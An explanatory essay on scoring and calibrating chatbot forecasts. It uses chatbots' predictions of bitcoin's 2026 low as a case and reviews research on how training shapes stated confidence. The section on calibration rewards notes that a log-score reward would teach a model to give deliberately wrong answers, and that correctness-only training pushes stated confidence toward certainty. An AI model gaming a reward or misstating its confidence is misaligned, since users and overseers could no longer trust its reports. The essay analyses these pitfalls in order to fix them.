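The 40% in that example is invented, because Perplexity's phrase doesn't imply any particular number. "Highest-probability" only says that the second quarter is likelier than each of the alternatives. If there are six alternatives in all, anything above 17% can be enough. Both of these forecasts have April to June 2027 as their highest-probability window:

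| When the bull run starts | Cautious forecast | Started by the end of the period | Confident forecast | Started by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2026 | 5% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| January–March 2027 | 18% | 23% | 7% | 9% |
| April–June 2027 | 25% | 48% | 80% | 89% |
| July–September 2027 | 20% | 68% | 6% | 95% |
| October–December 2027 | 16% | 84% | 3% | 98% |
| 2028 or later, or never | 16% | | 2% | |

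Perplexity's phrase is consistent with both forecasts, but the difference between them matters to anyone who plans around the date. Someone who borrows money to buy bitcoin and must repay it in July 2027 has a 52% chance of having to repay too early under the cautious forecast and an 11% chance under the confident one.

A distribution like this can also get a score that gives credit for near misses. The columns headed "Started by the end of the period" turn the date into five yes-or-no questions, such as "Will the bull run have started by the end of June 2027?" The ranked probability score adds up the squared errors on those questions:

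$$\text{RPS}=\sum_{k=1}^{5}(F_k-O_k)^2,$$

where $F_k$ is the stated probability that the event has happened by the end of period $k$, and $O_k$ is 1 if it has and 0 if it hasn't. Lower is better.

| Actual start | Cautious forecast | Confident forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2027 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| July–September 2027 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 2028 or later, or never | 1.45 | 2.66 |

The confident forecast scores far better than the cautious one if the bull run starts in the named quarter. It scores worse if the run starts later, and the penalty grows with the delay. The cautious forecast scores slightly better for the third quarter than for the second because it gives a 52% chance that the run starts after June. An answer that names only a window can't be scored this way because the reader would have to supply the probabilities.

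Users can get the missing numbers by asking for the chance that the event will have happened by the end of each quarter. This chance should never fall from one quarter to the next, so users can quickly check the answers for contradictions.

### Why market lows are hard to time

The date of a market low is harder to predict than most dates, and it is also hard to recognize when it arrives. An investor can see that a day's price is the lowest so far, but only later prices can show whether it is the final low.

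Waiting for confirmation of a recovery is expensive. The Straits Times' *Bitcoin falls to more than 2-year low as global markets sink* (2026) reports that bitcoin fell to \$55,533 on 21 November 2026. An investor who waited for Glassnode's level of \$68,000 would have paid 22% more. Weaker signs of recovery come sooner but are less reliable, as the 23% rise in February and March showed.

A forecast of a low also tends to defeat itself if people trust it, because they trade on it. Suppose bitcoin costs \$70,000 and everyone believes that it will bottom at \$50,000 in October and reach \$90,000 the following summer. Owners would sell now, so the price would drop long before October. As it approached \$50,000, buyers expecting \$90,000 would outbid one another, and the price might never fall that far. The forecast would have changed both the date and the level of the low. This doesn't apply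 to a forecast that few people know or believe, so someone with better information than the market might still predict the low.

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the argument a mathematical form in 1965. He considered a futures contract, which fixes a price today for delivery at a later date $T$. Suppose that today's futures price $F_t$ equals the best forecast of the price at delivery, $S_T$, given everything known today, $I_t$. Then the expected futures price tomorrow is

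$$E[F_{t+1}\mid I_t]=E\bigl[E[S_T\mid I_{t+1}]\mid I_t\bigr]=E[S_T\mid I_t]=F_t.$$

In the middle step, today's best guess of tomorrow's best guess equals today's best guess. If traders knew of a reason to expect a higher forecast tomorrow, they would already have raised today's, so only unexpected news can move the price. The conclusion changes slightly for a share or a bitcoin, because investors need some expected return for holding it.

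Samuelson assumed in his proof that prices already reflect the best forecast, so the proof can't show that real prices do. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices can't fully reflect all information. If they did, nobody could profit from gathering information, so people would stop paying to gather it.

#### How far an ideal forecaster could get

Some things about a low remain predictable even when the direction of prices isn't. Take a price that follows a random walk for a year, with up and down moves equally likely and no change in volatility. By a result known as the arcsine law, the chance that the year's low comes within the first fraction $x$ of the year is

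$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{x}.$$

This gives 33% each for the first and last quarters and 17% each for the middle two. The low tends to come near the start of the year if the price happens to rise over the year, and near the end if it happens to fall. Before the year begins, an honest forecaster in such a market could not give any quarter more than a one-in-three chance of containing the low. The forecaster could still call the last quarter a "highest-probability window", tied with the first, but would be wrong two times in three.

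Real markets are somewhat more predictable than that. John Campbell and Robert Shiller found in 1988 that American shares tended to earn less over the following years when their prices were high relative to dividends and past earnings. However, this relationship is little help in predicting when a fall will begin or end. Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal concluded in 2008 that the best-known predictors of share returns would not have helped an investor time the market using the information then available. The stock-news forecasts by GPT-4o that Chen, Didisheim and Somoza tested covered only the same or the next trading session.

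The size of price moves is easier to forecast than their direction, because turbulent periods tend to persist. In the stock study by Chen, Green and colleagues, GPT-4o likewise gave reasonable ranges but poor single-value forecasts.

"Nobody can time the market" is therefore a fair warning about the date of a low, whatever led the model to write it. But the warning doesn't mean that all dates are equally likely, or that nobody can estimate the chance that a particular low will hold. ChatGPT gave such estimates for bitcoin in 2026.

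### Chatbots on bitcoin's 2026 low

Bitcoin peaked above \$126,000 in October 2025 and had lost about half its value by early February. Later that month, CryptoPotato's *We Asked AI* (2026) reported that ChatGPT gave a 35% chance that \$60,000 was the bottom. Its most likely scenario was a further fall to between \$50,000 and \$52,000, and it rated a crash to between \$40,000 and \$45,000 highly unlikely. In March, with bitcoin back at around \$70,000, ChatGPT gave a 45% chance that the price had already bottomed out and a 20% chance of one last drop to between \$48,000 and \$52,000, but CryptoPotato didn't report what the remaining 35% covered.

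Bitcoin broke the February low on 5 June. The Korea Times' *Bitcoin drops below \$60,000, first since October 2024* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, misprints the price as \$59.7709, evidently meaning \$59,770.90. This is below Reuters' February figure, and November's figure of \$55,533 is low enough that a difference between price sources would not change the result. The 35% forecast therefore has a squared error of $0.35^2=0.1225$ and the 45% forecast one of $0.45^2=0.2025$.

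Both forecasts beat the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored, but this shows very little, because they concern the same low and so share one outcome. Any lower probability would have scored even better. CryptoPotato's March article also shows how a paraphrase can change a forecast. It says both chatbots considered it most likely that bitcoin had already bottomed out. A 45% chance can be the largest of several scenarios, but ChatGPT still rated the low more likely to break than to hold.

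A random walk offers a rough benchmark for the March forecast. The chance of touching a lower price by a deadline is twice the chance of being below it at the deadline, so the chance that the \$60,000 low would hold from a price of \$70,000 is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(70/60)}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}\right)-1.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\sigma$ is the annual volatility and $T$ is the time left in years. With an assumed volatility of 50% and a deadline at the end of 2026, the formula gives about 27%. A volatility of 60% gives 23%, and 40% gives 33%. An expected upward trend would raise these figures, while a later deadline would lower them. ChatGPT's 45% was somewhat optimistic by this standard, but one broken low isn't enough evidence to tell which number was better.

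#### The dates

In February, CryptoPotato's *When Will Bitcoin’s (BTC) Bear Market End?* (2026) reported answers from the other chatbots, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, which gave dates or price levels without probabilities. Later events tested these answers in different ways.

| Chatbot | Forecast in February 2026 | What had happened by 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | The decline could end in the second quarter | A new low in June, and lower ones in November and December |
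| Gemini | The low may not come until late 2026, "especially around October or November" | A low of \$55,533 in November, which bitcoin broke on 3 December |
| Grok | The decline would last until the end of the year, with a possible fall to \$55,000, or lower after an event such as a major war | A fall to about \$41,400 |

Perplexity's date did worst. Its forecast assumed that the panic in February marked the bottom, and included a record price of around \$150,000 before the new year. June 2026 was bitcoin's worst month in four years (The Jerusalem Post, *Bitcoin records its worst month in 4 years*, 2026), and November was worse.

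At the end of November, Gemini's and Grok's predictions looked very good, because bitcoin's low so far had come in one of Gemini's two months and within 1% of Grok's price. *Bitcoin hits two-year low as AI, quantum concerns rattle crypto* (The Straits Times) describes a fall below \$50,800 on 3 December, after American security officials urged operators of sensitive systems to adopt encryption that quantum computers can't break. *Bitcoin tumbles below \$42,000 for first time in nearly three years* (Nicolle, 2026) reports a low of \$41,985 on 4 December, and *Bitcoin plunges towards \$40,000 as crypto borrowers face mounting pressure* (Lacsina) reports a fall to \$41,399 a day later.

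The new lows came in December, which fits Gemini's broad phrase, "late 2026", but not its narrower one, October and November. Bitcoin was now about 25% below Grok's \$55,000, a clear miss unless the American and Israeli war with Iran, which began around the start of March, counts as the major war that Grok had allowed for. ChatGPT had similarly said in February that a crash to the low \$40,000s would require something like a new war. The war began within weeks, but bitcoin then rose to \$74,000, and the crash came nine months later amid fears about encryption.

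Gemini may have based its date on a popular rule rather than any insight into the market. Its answer was conditional on bitcoin following a "four-year" script. *What Bitcoin Needs for a 2027 Rebound* (finanzen.at, 2026) describes a pattern in which a bear market reaches its low about a year after the peak, and cites the analyst Benjamin Cowen, who expected the low in the fourth quarter on that basis. Adding a year to the October 2025 peak gives October 2026. A chatbot that repeats such a rule can be right when the rule is right, but its date adds nothing for someone who already knows the rule.

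Human forecasters don't appear to have done better in this episode. Nicolle reports that the bank Standard Chartered cut its year-end forecast from \$100,000 to \$60,000 only as the price collapsed. On 2 December the asset manager CoinShares forecast a range of \$60,000 to \$90,000 for 2027, which nobody can score yet.

#### Weak evidence about the chatbots

CryptoPotato doesn't publish its prompts or the chatbots' full answers, and it doesn't say which versions it used or whether they searched the web. Its writers choose what to quote. The March article opens by saying that most of the answers were promising for bitcoin and that it gives "the most interesting part". A reader can't tell whether asking the same question in a new chat would have produced 35% again or a different figure, such as 60%.

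Asking several chatbots also makes it likely that one will be right by chance. Perplexity's prediction of the second quarter and Gemini's of late 2026 together cover six of the ten months from March to December. If the turning point was equally likely to fall in each of those months, one of the two chatbots would be right 60% of the time by chance. Price predictions can be right by chance even more easily. In February alone, ChatGPT mentioned lows of \$60,000, \$50,000 to \$52,000, \$40,000 to \$45,000 and below \$35,000.

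Gemini's answer in late November should not count as a successful prediction, because it gave no probability that bitcoin would fall. It only calculated that a fall of 65% to 70% from the peak would put a possible floor between \$38,000 and \$45,000. Bitcoin entered that range within two weeks, but the calculation would have been equally correct if the price had doubled.

The final low may still be to come. If bitcoin falls to \$30,000 in 2027, every predicted date in 2026 will have been wrong, including the one that looked right in November.

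### The surprisingly-early bias

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines can make a perfectly calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated, as Lehmann (2025) shows in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*. This further problem would remain even if CryptoPotato had published thousands of complete answers with probabilities. An election has a set date, but a market crash or an earthquake can happen at any time before a deadline. If it happens early, the question is settled and can be scored; otherwise the question stays open and is left out of the analysis.

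Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 100 events a 40% chance of happening within one year, and another 100 events a 40% chance of happening within four years, spread evenly over the four years. After one year, all the one-year questions are settled, and 40 of those events have happened. Ten of the four-year events have also happened, while the other 90 questions are still open. A researcher who collects every settled question has 110, and the event happened in 50 of them, or 45%. The forecaster seems to have underestimated the chances, even though the forecasts were calibrated.

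Lehmann simulated 100,000 independent events that could happen at different times, each with its own randomly drawn deadline, and a forecaster who knew the true probability that each event would happen by its deadline. Lehmann then measured the forecaster's calibration at ten points in time, using only the outcomes visible by then. At every point except the last, events seemed to happen more often than the forecaster had predicted. The forecasts matched the frequencies only after all the deadlines had passed.

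The bias also appears in real data. Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, as of August 2024. Only 35 of the questions had deadlines after that date. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they had done in August 2021. Including those 35 questions raised the observed frequency of events, for a given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. The direction was never in doubt, since all 35 events had happened, but the size is notable for 1.7% of the questions. (Metaculus corrects for this in its public track record.)

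A set with more long-range questions could have a much larger bias. If many users ask chatbots for the chance of a market crash by 2030, a researcher who scores the settled answers in 2027 will see only crashes, and the chatbots will seem to have underestimated the danger. Benchmarks built from resolved prediction-market questions could also have this bias if they include questions that closed before their deadlines.

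For a claim that a low will hold, the bias is reversed, because only failure can settle the question early. Researchers could score ChatGPT's 35% forecast in 2026 because bitcoin fell below \$60,000. If the low had held, the claim would still be open, and its eventual squared error of $0.65^2=0.4225$ would be missing from the record. A calibrated forecaster who always says 35% should have an average squared error of $0.35\times0.4225+0.65\times0.1225\approx0.23$ in the long run. Scoring only the lows that have already broken gives 0.1225 every time, which understates the forecaster's average error but also makes 35% look too high.

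Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every forecast whose deadline hasn't passed, even if the outcome is already known. This can mean a long wait. In 2008 the United States Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in California over the following 30 years. In 2019 earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck around Ridgecrest, in an area where the survey had given less than a 10% chance of one above 6.7. Nobody can fairly judge the whole set of forecasts before 2038, even though this one already looks badly wrong.

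Lehmann prefers forecasts spread over time because they avoid most of the wait. If the Geological Survey had given a probability for each year, researchers could already compare the probabilities for past years with what happened. Quarterly forecasts for a bull run can be scored in the same way. On 1 July 2027, a researcher could score the confident forecaster's 2%, 9% and 89%, because those deadlines would have passed. The researcher would have to wait for the later deadlines to score the 95% and 98%, even if the bull run had started in May.

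## What does training do to stated uncertainty?

A chatbot that warns that nobody can time the market and then names a year may have learned to do each at a different stage of training. Developers first train a model to continue text from the web, books and other sources (pre-training). They then train it to answer questions the way they want (post-training), using example answers, people's ratings and automatic checks of correctness. Any of these could encourage warnings, specific figures or both, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

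### How a warning and a date end up in one answer

The simplest explanation is that models imitate financial writing. Market commentary often says that forecasts are uncertain and then gives a price target. A model that has learned to continue such text would tend to produce both, without basing either on its own estimate. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from the answers alone. Researchers could test it directly by training two identical models, one with financial commentary and one without, and comparing their answers about market crashes.

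Human ratings could strengthen a model's habit of sounding sure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so models learn to sound sure. The paper cites earlier work for this claim and doesn't measure the effect itself.

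If raters do have this preference, even a mild one could matter. Reward models usually assume that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two rewards:

$$\Pr(\text{A preferred})=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer with a date to the same answer without one. The reward for the dated answer is then higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$, and training makes the model more likely to give dates on all such questions, even though 40% of raters preferred the answer without one. Raters may also like a warning, and an answer with both would then get the highest reward.

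Tests of correctness favour specific answers too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students facing hard exam questions, who guess because a blank earns nothing. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a chance $c$ of being right earns $c$ points on average, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. If the test deducted $k$ points for a wrong answer, a guess would earn

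$$c-k(1-c),$$

which is positive only if $c$ is greater than $k/(1+k)$. With a deduction of three points, guessing pays only above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the established benchmarks, because adding a few new tests of honesty would leave the old incentive in place.

Their argument concerns false statements of fact, but it would also apply to dates. If a test marks only the year, "Nobody can know, but probably 2027" scores the same as "2027", and both score higher on average than "Nobody can know". Such a test rewards giving a date but neither rewards nor penalizes the warning, so it would not push a model to drop a warning it had learned elsewhere.

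Developers' written rules could produce the same combination. OpenAI, in its Model Spec, and Anthropic, in its constitution for Claude, tell their models to convey uncertainty and avoid needless caveats. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec add that answers about financial matters should inform users without giving regulated advice, and that any disclaimer should be short. A model following this guidance might well answer a question about a crash with a brief warning and then some scenarios with dates. But the weak link between hedges and internal confidence in most models suggests that training only partly achieves what the developers want.

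### Calibration before and after post-training

In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the model's calibration on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. The probabilities the model assigned to the answer options closely matched how often those options were right before post-training, but matched less well afterwards. This result became the standard evidence that post-training damages calibration, but it concerns token probabilities, which chat users don't see.

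Training may harm stated confidence less than it harms token probabilities. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback were better calibrated in their stated confidence than in their token probabilities. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* found the same on future events. For Llama 3.3 70B, the expected calibration error was 0.119 for stated probabilities and 0.265 for the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The paper attributes this to the model writing out its reasoning first, which pushed the token probabilities towards 0 or 1.

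Damani and colleagues more recently compared a model before and after the kind of post-training that now produces most reasoning models. In this training, the model works through a problem in text and gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also trained a version with a calibration reward, described below.

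| Training | Accuracy on the trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced calibration error from 0.53 to 0.37 on the trained task but made calibration worse on the six other tasks. The paper's abstract says that it hurts calibration, which is true only of those other tasks.

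The smaller calibration error on the trained task seems to come entirely from the model getting more questions right. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. That sum was about 93% on both sets of tasks before training and 100% on both afterwards. The Brier scores after training were 0.37 and 0.46, the same as the error rates, which is what a model would score if it claimed certainty every time. Its confidence no longer helped to separate right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.50, the same as chance).

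Rewarding a model only for correct answers doesn't directly encourage it to state 100% confidence. If an answer has a chance $c$ of being right, its expected reward is $c$ whatever confidence the model states. Damani and colleagues didn't ask the model they trained this way for its confidence until training was over. The rise to near certainty must therefore be a side effect, perhaps of learning to commit to one answer while reasoning.

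The figures show that training for correct answers can leave a model's stated confidence uninformative. They come from a small model answering factual questions, so they don't show how overconfident a current chatbot would be about a recession.

### Why squared error rewards honesty

The remedy is a reward that depends on the stated probability. The Brier score can supply one because it is proper. If the evidence gives a recession a probability $q$ and a model states $p$, the expected Brier loss is, as before,

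$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $p=q$. For a recession with a 60% chance, stating 60% has an expected loss of 0.24, stating 50% has one of 0.25 and stating 90% has one of 0.33.

The squares are essential. If the loss were the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, its expected value would be

$$q(1-p)+(1-q)p=q+(1-2q)p.$$

With $q=0.6$, the expected loss is $0.6-0.2p$, which is lowest at $p=1$. A model trained on this loss would learn to call an event certain whenever its chance is above 50%.

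### A reward for calibrated answers

A Brier loss on its own is not enough when the model chooses its own answer. A model could give an absurd answer with a confidence of zero and score perfectly. Damani and colleagues therefore subtract the Brier loss from the reward for a correct answer. With a stated confidence $p$, the model receives $1-(1-p)^2$ if its answer is right and $-p^2$ if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance $c$ of being right, the expected reward is

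$$c-c(1-p)^2-(1-c)p^2=c^2-(p-c)^2.$$

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right and reduces the reward otherwise. The remaining term, $c^2$, is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer with an honest confidence. If a crash has a 40% chance of happening in 2027 and a 30% chance in 2028, the average reward is 0.16 for "2027, 40%", 0.09 for "2028, 30%" and −0.20 for "2027, 100%".

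The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, doesn't work in this combination. It adds $\ln p$ to the reward for a right answer and $\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one. An answer with a 60% chance, honestly reported, would then earn

$$0.6+0.6\ln0.6+0.4\ln0.4\approx-0.07,$$

while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns 0. The model would learn to be wrong on purpose.

Training with the Brier reward gave about the same accuracy on the trained task as the ordinary reward, and reduced calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03. On the six other tasks, the error was 0.21, much lower than the 0.46 with the ordinary reward but still large. The model trained with the Brier reward also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question.

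Training with a calibration reward lowered calibration error more than prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty did. The model trained only for correct answers had a calibration error of 0.37, which fell only to 0.34 when it was asked to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. The model trained with the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

This training aligns stated confidence with correctness, not with internal confidence, and Damani and colleagues didn't test it on future events.

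### Training on events after they resolve

Forecasting seems well suited to such rewards because each event's outcome provides an answer to score against. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used 5,120 yes-or-no questions to train Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized Alibaba model. Software wrote each question from news published before a cutoff date, and the model saw only information from before that date. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read later news to determine what had happened.

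For each question, Qwen3 made four attempts, each producing its own reasoning and probability. The reward was the logarithmic score, which is safe here because the question fixes the event, so the model can't choose an easier one to predict. Suppose the four attempts give a recession 40%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and the recession happens. The rewards are −0.92, −0.51, −0.36 and −0.22, averaging −0.50. Training makes the reasoning behind the above-average forecasts (70% and 80%) more likely, and the reasoning behind the 40% forecast less likely.

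If the evidence pointed to 60%, this one update pushed the model the wrong way. Updates from similar events that didn't happen would push it back, so the method relies on many questions. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, call this the problem of noisy and sparse outcomes. They add that developers can't easily use events the model has already read about, which rules out most of history. They also note that rewards may reinforce poor reasoning, because a yes-or-no question is easy to get right for bad reasons.

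Turtel and colleagues tested the trained model on questions from February 2025 onward. On 293 questions from Metaculus, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247, barely better than always answering 50%, to 0.179, and reduced its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved the Brier score only to 0.239 and didn't improve calibration. The trained model also beat an untrained Alibaba model seven times its size.

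The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind the method, so an outside test is valuable. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* includes one, on questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The trained model again beat the original Qwen3-32B on questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. But on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, its Brier score was 0.258, worse than the original's 0.238 and the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% to every question.

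The original experiment used forecasts of events days to several weeks ahead. A developer who wants to train a model on the chance of a crash by 2029 has to wait until 2029, because training sooner would introduce Lehmann's surprisingly-early bias and teach the model to expect too many crashes. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a live environment that trains models on real outcomes as they arrive, but a live system can't shorten the wait.

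### Correcting the probability afterwards

Developers can also leave the model alone and adjust its forecasts. Platt scaling, a standard method, fits a curve with two adjustable numbers to past forecasts and outcomes. One version is

$$p'=\sigma\!\left(w\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for ratings. With $w=0.5$ and $b=0$, a forecast of 90% becomes 75%, 10% becomes 25% and 50% stays as it is. This reduces overconfidence, but every 90% forecast gets the same correction, whatever the question.

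The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* uses both the question and a chatbot's stated probability to correct the forecast. The calibrator is a second, much smaller language model, with a billion parameters. It produces a distribution of plausible probabilities for the event, built from beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1. The mean of the distribution is the corrected forecast, and the spread shows the calibrator's uncertainty about that forecast.

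The calibrator can't learn how wide its distribution should be from outcomes alone, because the training loss for outcomes depends only on the mean. A beta distribution with parameters 30 and 20 and one with parameters 3 and 2 both have a mean of 0.6, so they get the same loss, even though their standard deviations are 0.07 and 0.20. The researchers therefore also train the calibrator to match the distribution of human forecasts on each question, so it learns to give a wide distribution when forecasters on Metaculus disagree widely. Polymarket doesn't record individual forecasts, so there the researchers use the movement of the price over time, which is a rougher guide to disagreement.

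For Claude Sonnet 4, the calibrator improved the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125 and the calibration error from 0.104 to 0.027. Platt scaling achieved most of the same improvement, reaching 0.129 and 0.034. The calibrator's advantage is clearer on Kalshi, which supplied no training questions for any of these methods.

| Forecasts from Qwen3-32B | Brier score, Metaculus and Polymarket | Calibration error | Brier score, Kalshi | Calibration error |
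|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| After Future-as-Label training | 0.137 | 0.046 | 0.258 | 0.159 |
| After the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.059 |

Platt scaling and Future-as-Label training both helped on the first set of questions and hurt on Kalshi. This may be because the share of listed events that happen differs from site to site, so a correction that suits one site can be wrong for another. The same could happen when a developer calibrates a chatbot on prediction-market questions and people ask it about house prices.

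The paper also tested whether models can report how sure they are of their own probabilities. The models' stated confidence in a forecast was a poor guide to its error, while the spread of the calibrator's distribution rose fairly consistently with the error. An ordinary user who asks a model how sure it is of a forecast therefore probably won't learn much from the answer.

The calibrator aligns probabilities with outcomes and human forecasts. It has no access to the chatbot's internal confidence. The researchers tested it on future events but left out sport, weather and cryptocurrency as too hard to model.

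Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) intervene earlier in *CHAIN*, while the system is still combining its evidence. One problem they address is news articles that repeat each other. Suppose three articles each describe a different cause that has a 50% chance of making a bank fail. If the causes are independent, the bank's chance of failing is $1-0.5^3=87.5\%$. If the three articles repeat one report, the chance is still 50%. CHAIN maps the causal claims in the articles, discards chains of claims that overlap too much, and combines the rest with the model's own estimate. In their tests on forecasting questions, using models from 2024 and early 2025, CHAIN was better calibrated and more accurate than 13 other methods. Like the calibrator, CHAIN aims to make stated probabilities match outcomes rather than the model's internal confidence.

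### Teaching a model to hedge

Most chatbot answers about the future express doubt in words, and a corrected probability doesn't change the words. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, train models to choose hedges that match their internal confidence. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, builds its training examples in five steps:

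1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Split it into separate assertions.
3. Compare each assertion with the model's other answers to the same question, and take the share that don't contradict it as the model's confidence.
4. Choose a hedge for that confidence from a table based on how people interpret such phrases. For example, "likely" stands for 55% to 70%.
5. Put the hedged assertions back together as a new answer.

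The researchers then train the model on the new answers, so that it learns to hedge in a single answer. Suppose a model is asked ten times when the AI bubble will burst, and four of its answers are 2027. Each of those four matches three of the other nine, so the confidence is 33%. The training example would read, "It is somewhat doubtful that the bubble will burst in 2027."

On trivia questions, the method raised the faithfulness score of OLMo2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the model to express uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58. The gain carried over to two other collections of questions. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

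The tuned model's score of 0.78 is only slightly above the 0.75 that a model would get by putting the same middling hedge on every answer. But the tuned model's hedges varied widely, and assigning the same mix of phrases to the answers at random would have scored roughly 0.64, so the hedges did carry information about the model's confidence.

More than half of the tuned model's responses paired an answer with "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." Most people would read this sentence as a denial, even though Michell was the model's answer. The wording reflects low agreement between repeated answers, and 5% is "impossible" in the table.

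The method tunes a model to match its wording to its internal confidence, without using the correct answers. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a tuned model can therefore still be confidently wrong. They tested the method only on factual questions.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead matches hedging phrases to how often answers are right. Its system rewrites a finished answer without retraining the model. The system can use any of several confidence signals, of which agreement among 20 answers to the same question worked best. It takes an answer from the largest group of agreeing answers and corrects its confidence with Platt scaling, fitted to questions with known answers. It then searches a list of hedging phrases for the five that convey the closest level of confidence to the corrected one. With these as a guide, a language model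 rewrites the answer.

Rewriting with agreement as the signal reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on three collections of questions. When the researchers fitted the correction on one collection and applied it to another, the reduction was 30% to 62%. However, language models stood in for human readers in compiling the list of phrases and judging the results, so the improvement depends on people interpreting the phrases as the models did. Yeh and colleagues didn't test questions about future events. Their method could apply to forecasts, but the correction would need a record of past forecasts and outcomes, which nobody has for questions such as when an AI bubble will burst.

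### What a better prompt can do

Users can change a chatbot's prompt but not its training. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024. One prompt was a plain request for a probability. The others added an instruction, such as to reason step by step, consider pros and cons or imagine high personal stakes.

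In the main analysis, none of the 37 prompt additions reliably improved the Brier score, and two made it worse by about 0.03. One of the two asked for Bayesian reasoning, which means starting from an initial probability and revising it with each piece of evidence. With this prompt, forecasts were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, up from 13, and the extra confidence wasn't justified. A simpler secondary analysis found small improvements from three prompts. Two of these, which asked about the frequency of similar events, improved the Brier score by 0.016 and 0.019.

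Longer prompts didn't help either. In a second study, which included OpenAI's early reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, the researchers tried 18 elaborate prompts, including combinations of the best instructions and prompts written by the developers' own tools. None beat the plain request after correction for the number of tests, and one written by superforecasters did worse.

With only 100 questions, the trial could have missed small benefits, and newer models may respond differently. It measured accuracy but did not measure calibration separately. One prompt included a warning about overconfidence, but the models' forecasts stayed about as far from 50% as before, and their accuracy hardly changed.

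## What do people take a hedged prediction to mean?

Eikema and colleagues trained a model to write "likely" when its confidence was between 55% and 70%. This helps only if readers attach a similar number to the word, and people have long disagreed about what such words mean.

In 1951 the CIA's analysts had to judge whether the Soviet Union and its allies would invade Yugoslavia. They wrote that it was "impossible to determine which course the Kremlin is likely to adopt", according to the report as reproduced by News Sniffer, a site that archives news articles. They then called an attack that year "a serious possibility". ChatGPT's answer about the AI bubble had the same form.

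Sherman Kent helped run the office that wrote the report. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalls the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asking him what odds "serious possibility" stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which did not happen that year. The chairman was startled because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. The members of the Board of National Estimates also disagreed among themselves. *How likely is "likely"?* (Collins, 2018) quotes an account in which Kent asked them for their figures and heard anything from 20% to 80%.

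### How far readers disagree

The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* tabulates the odds that intelligence analysts and policy officials attached to common phrases. Both groups most often took "might" to mean 50%, but only 66% of the analysts and 59% of the officials gave a figure within 10 points of that. Analysts most often took "serious possibility" to mean 60%, and officials 70%, but only about half of each group gave a figure within 10 points of their group's most common answer.

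"Possible" is even vaguer. People use and understand it to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how people express doubt.

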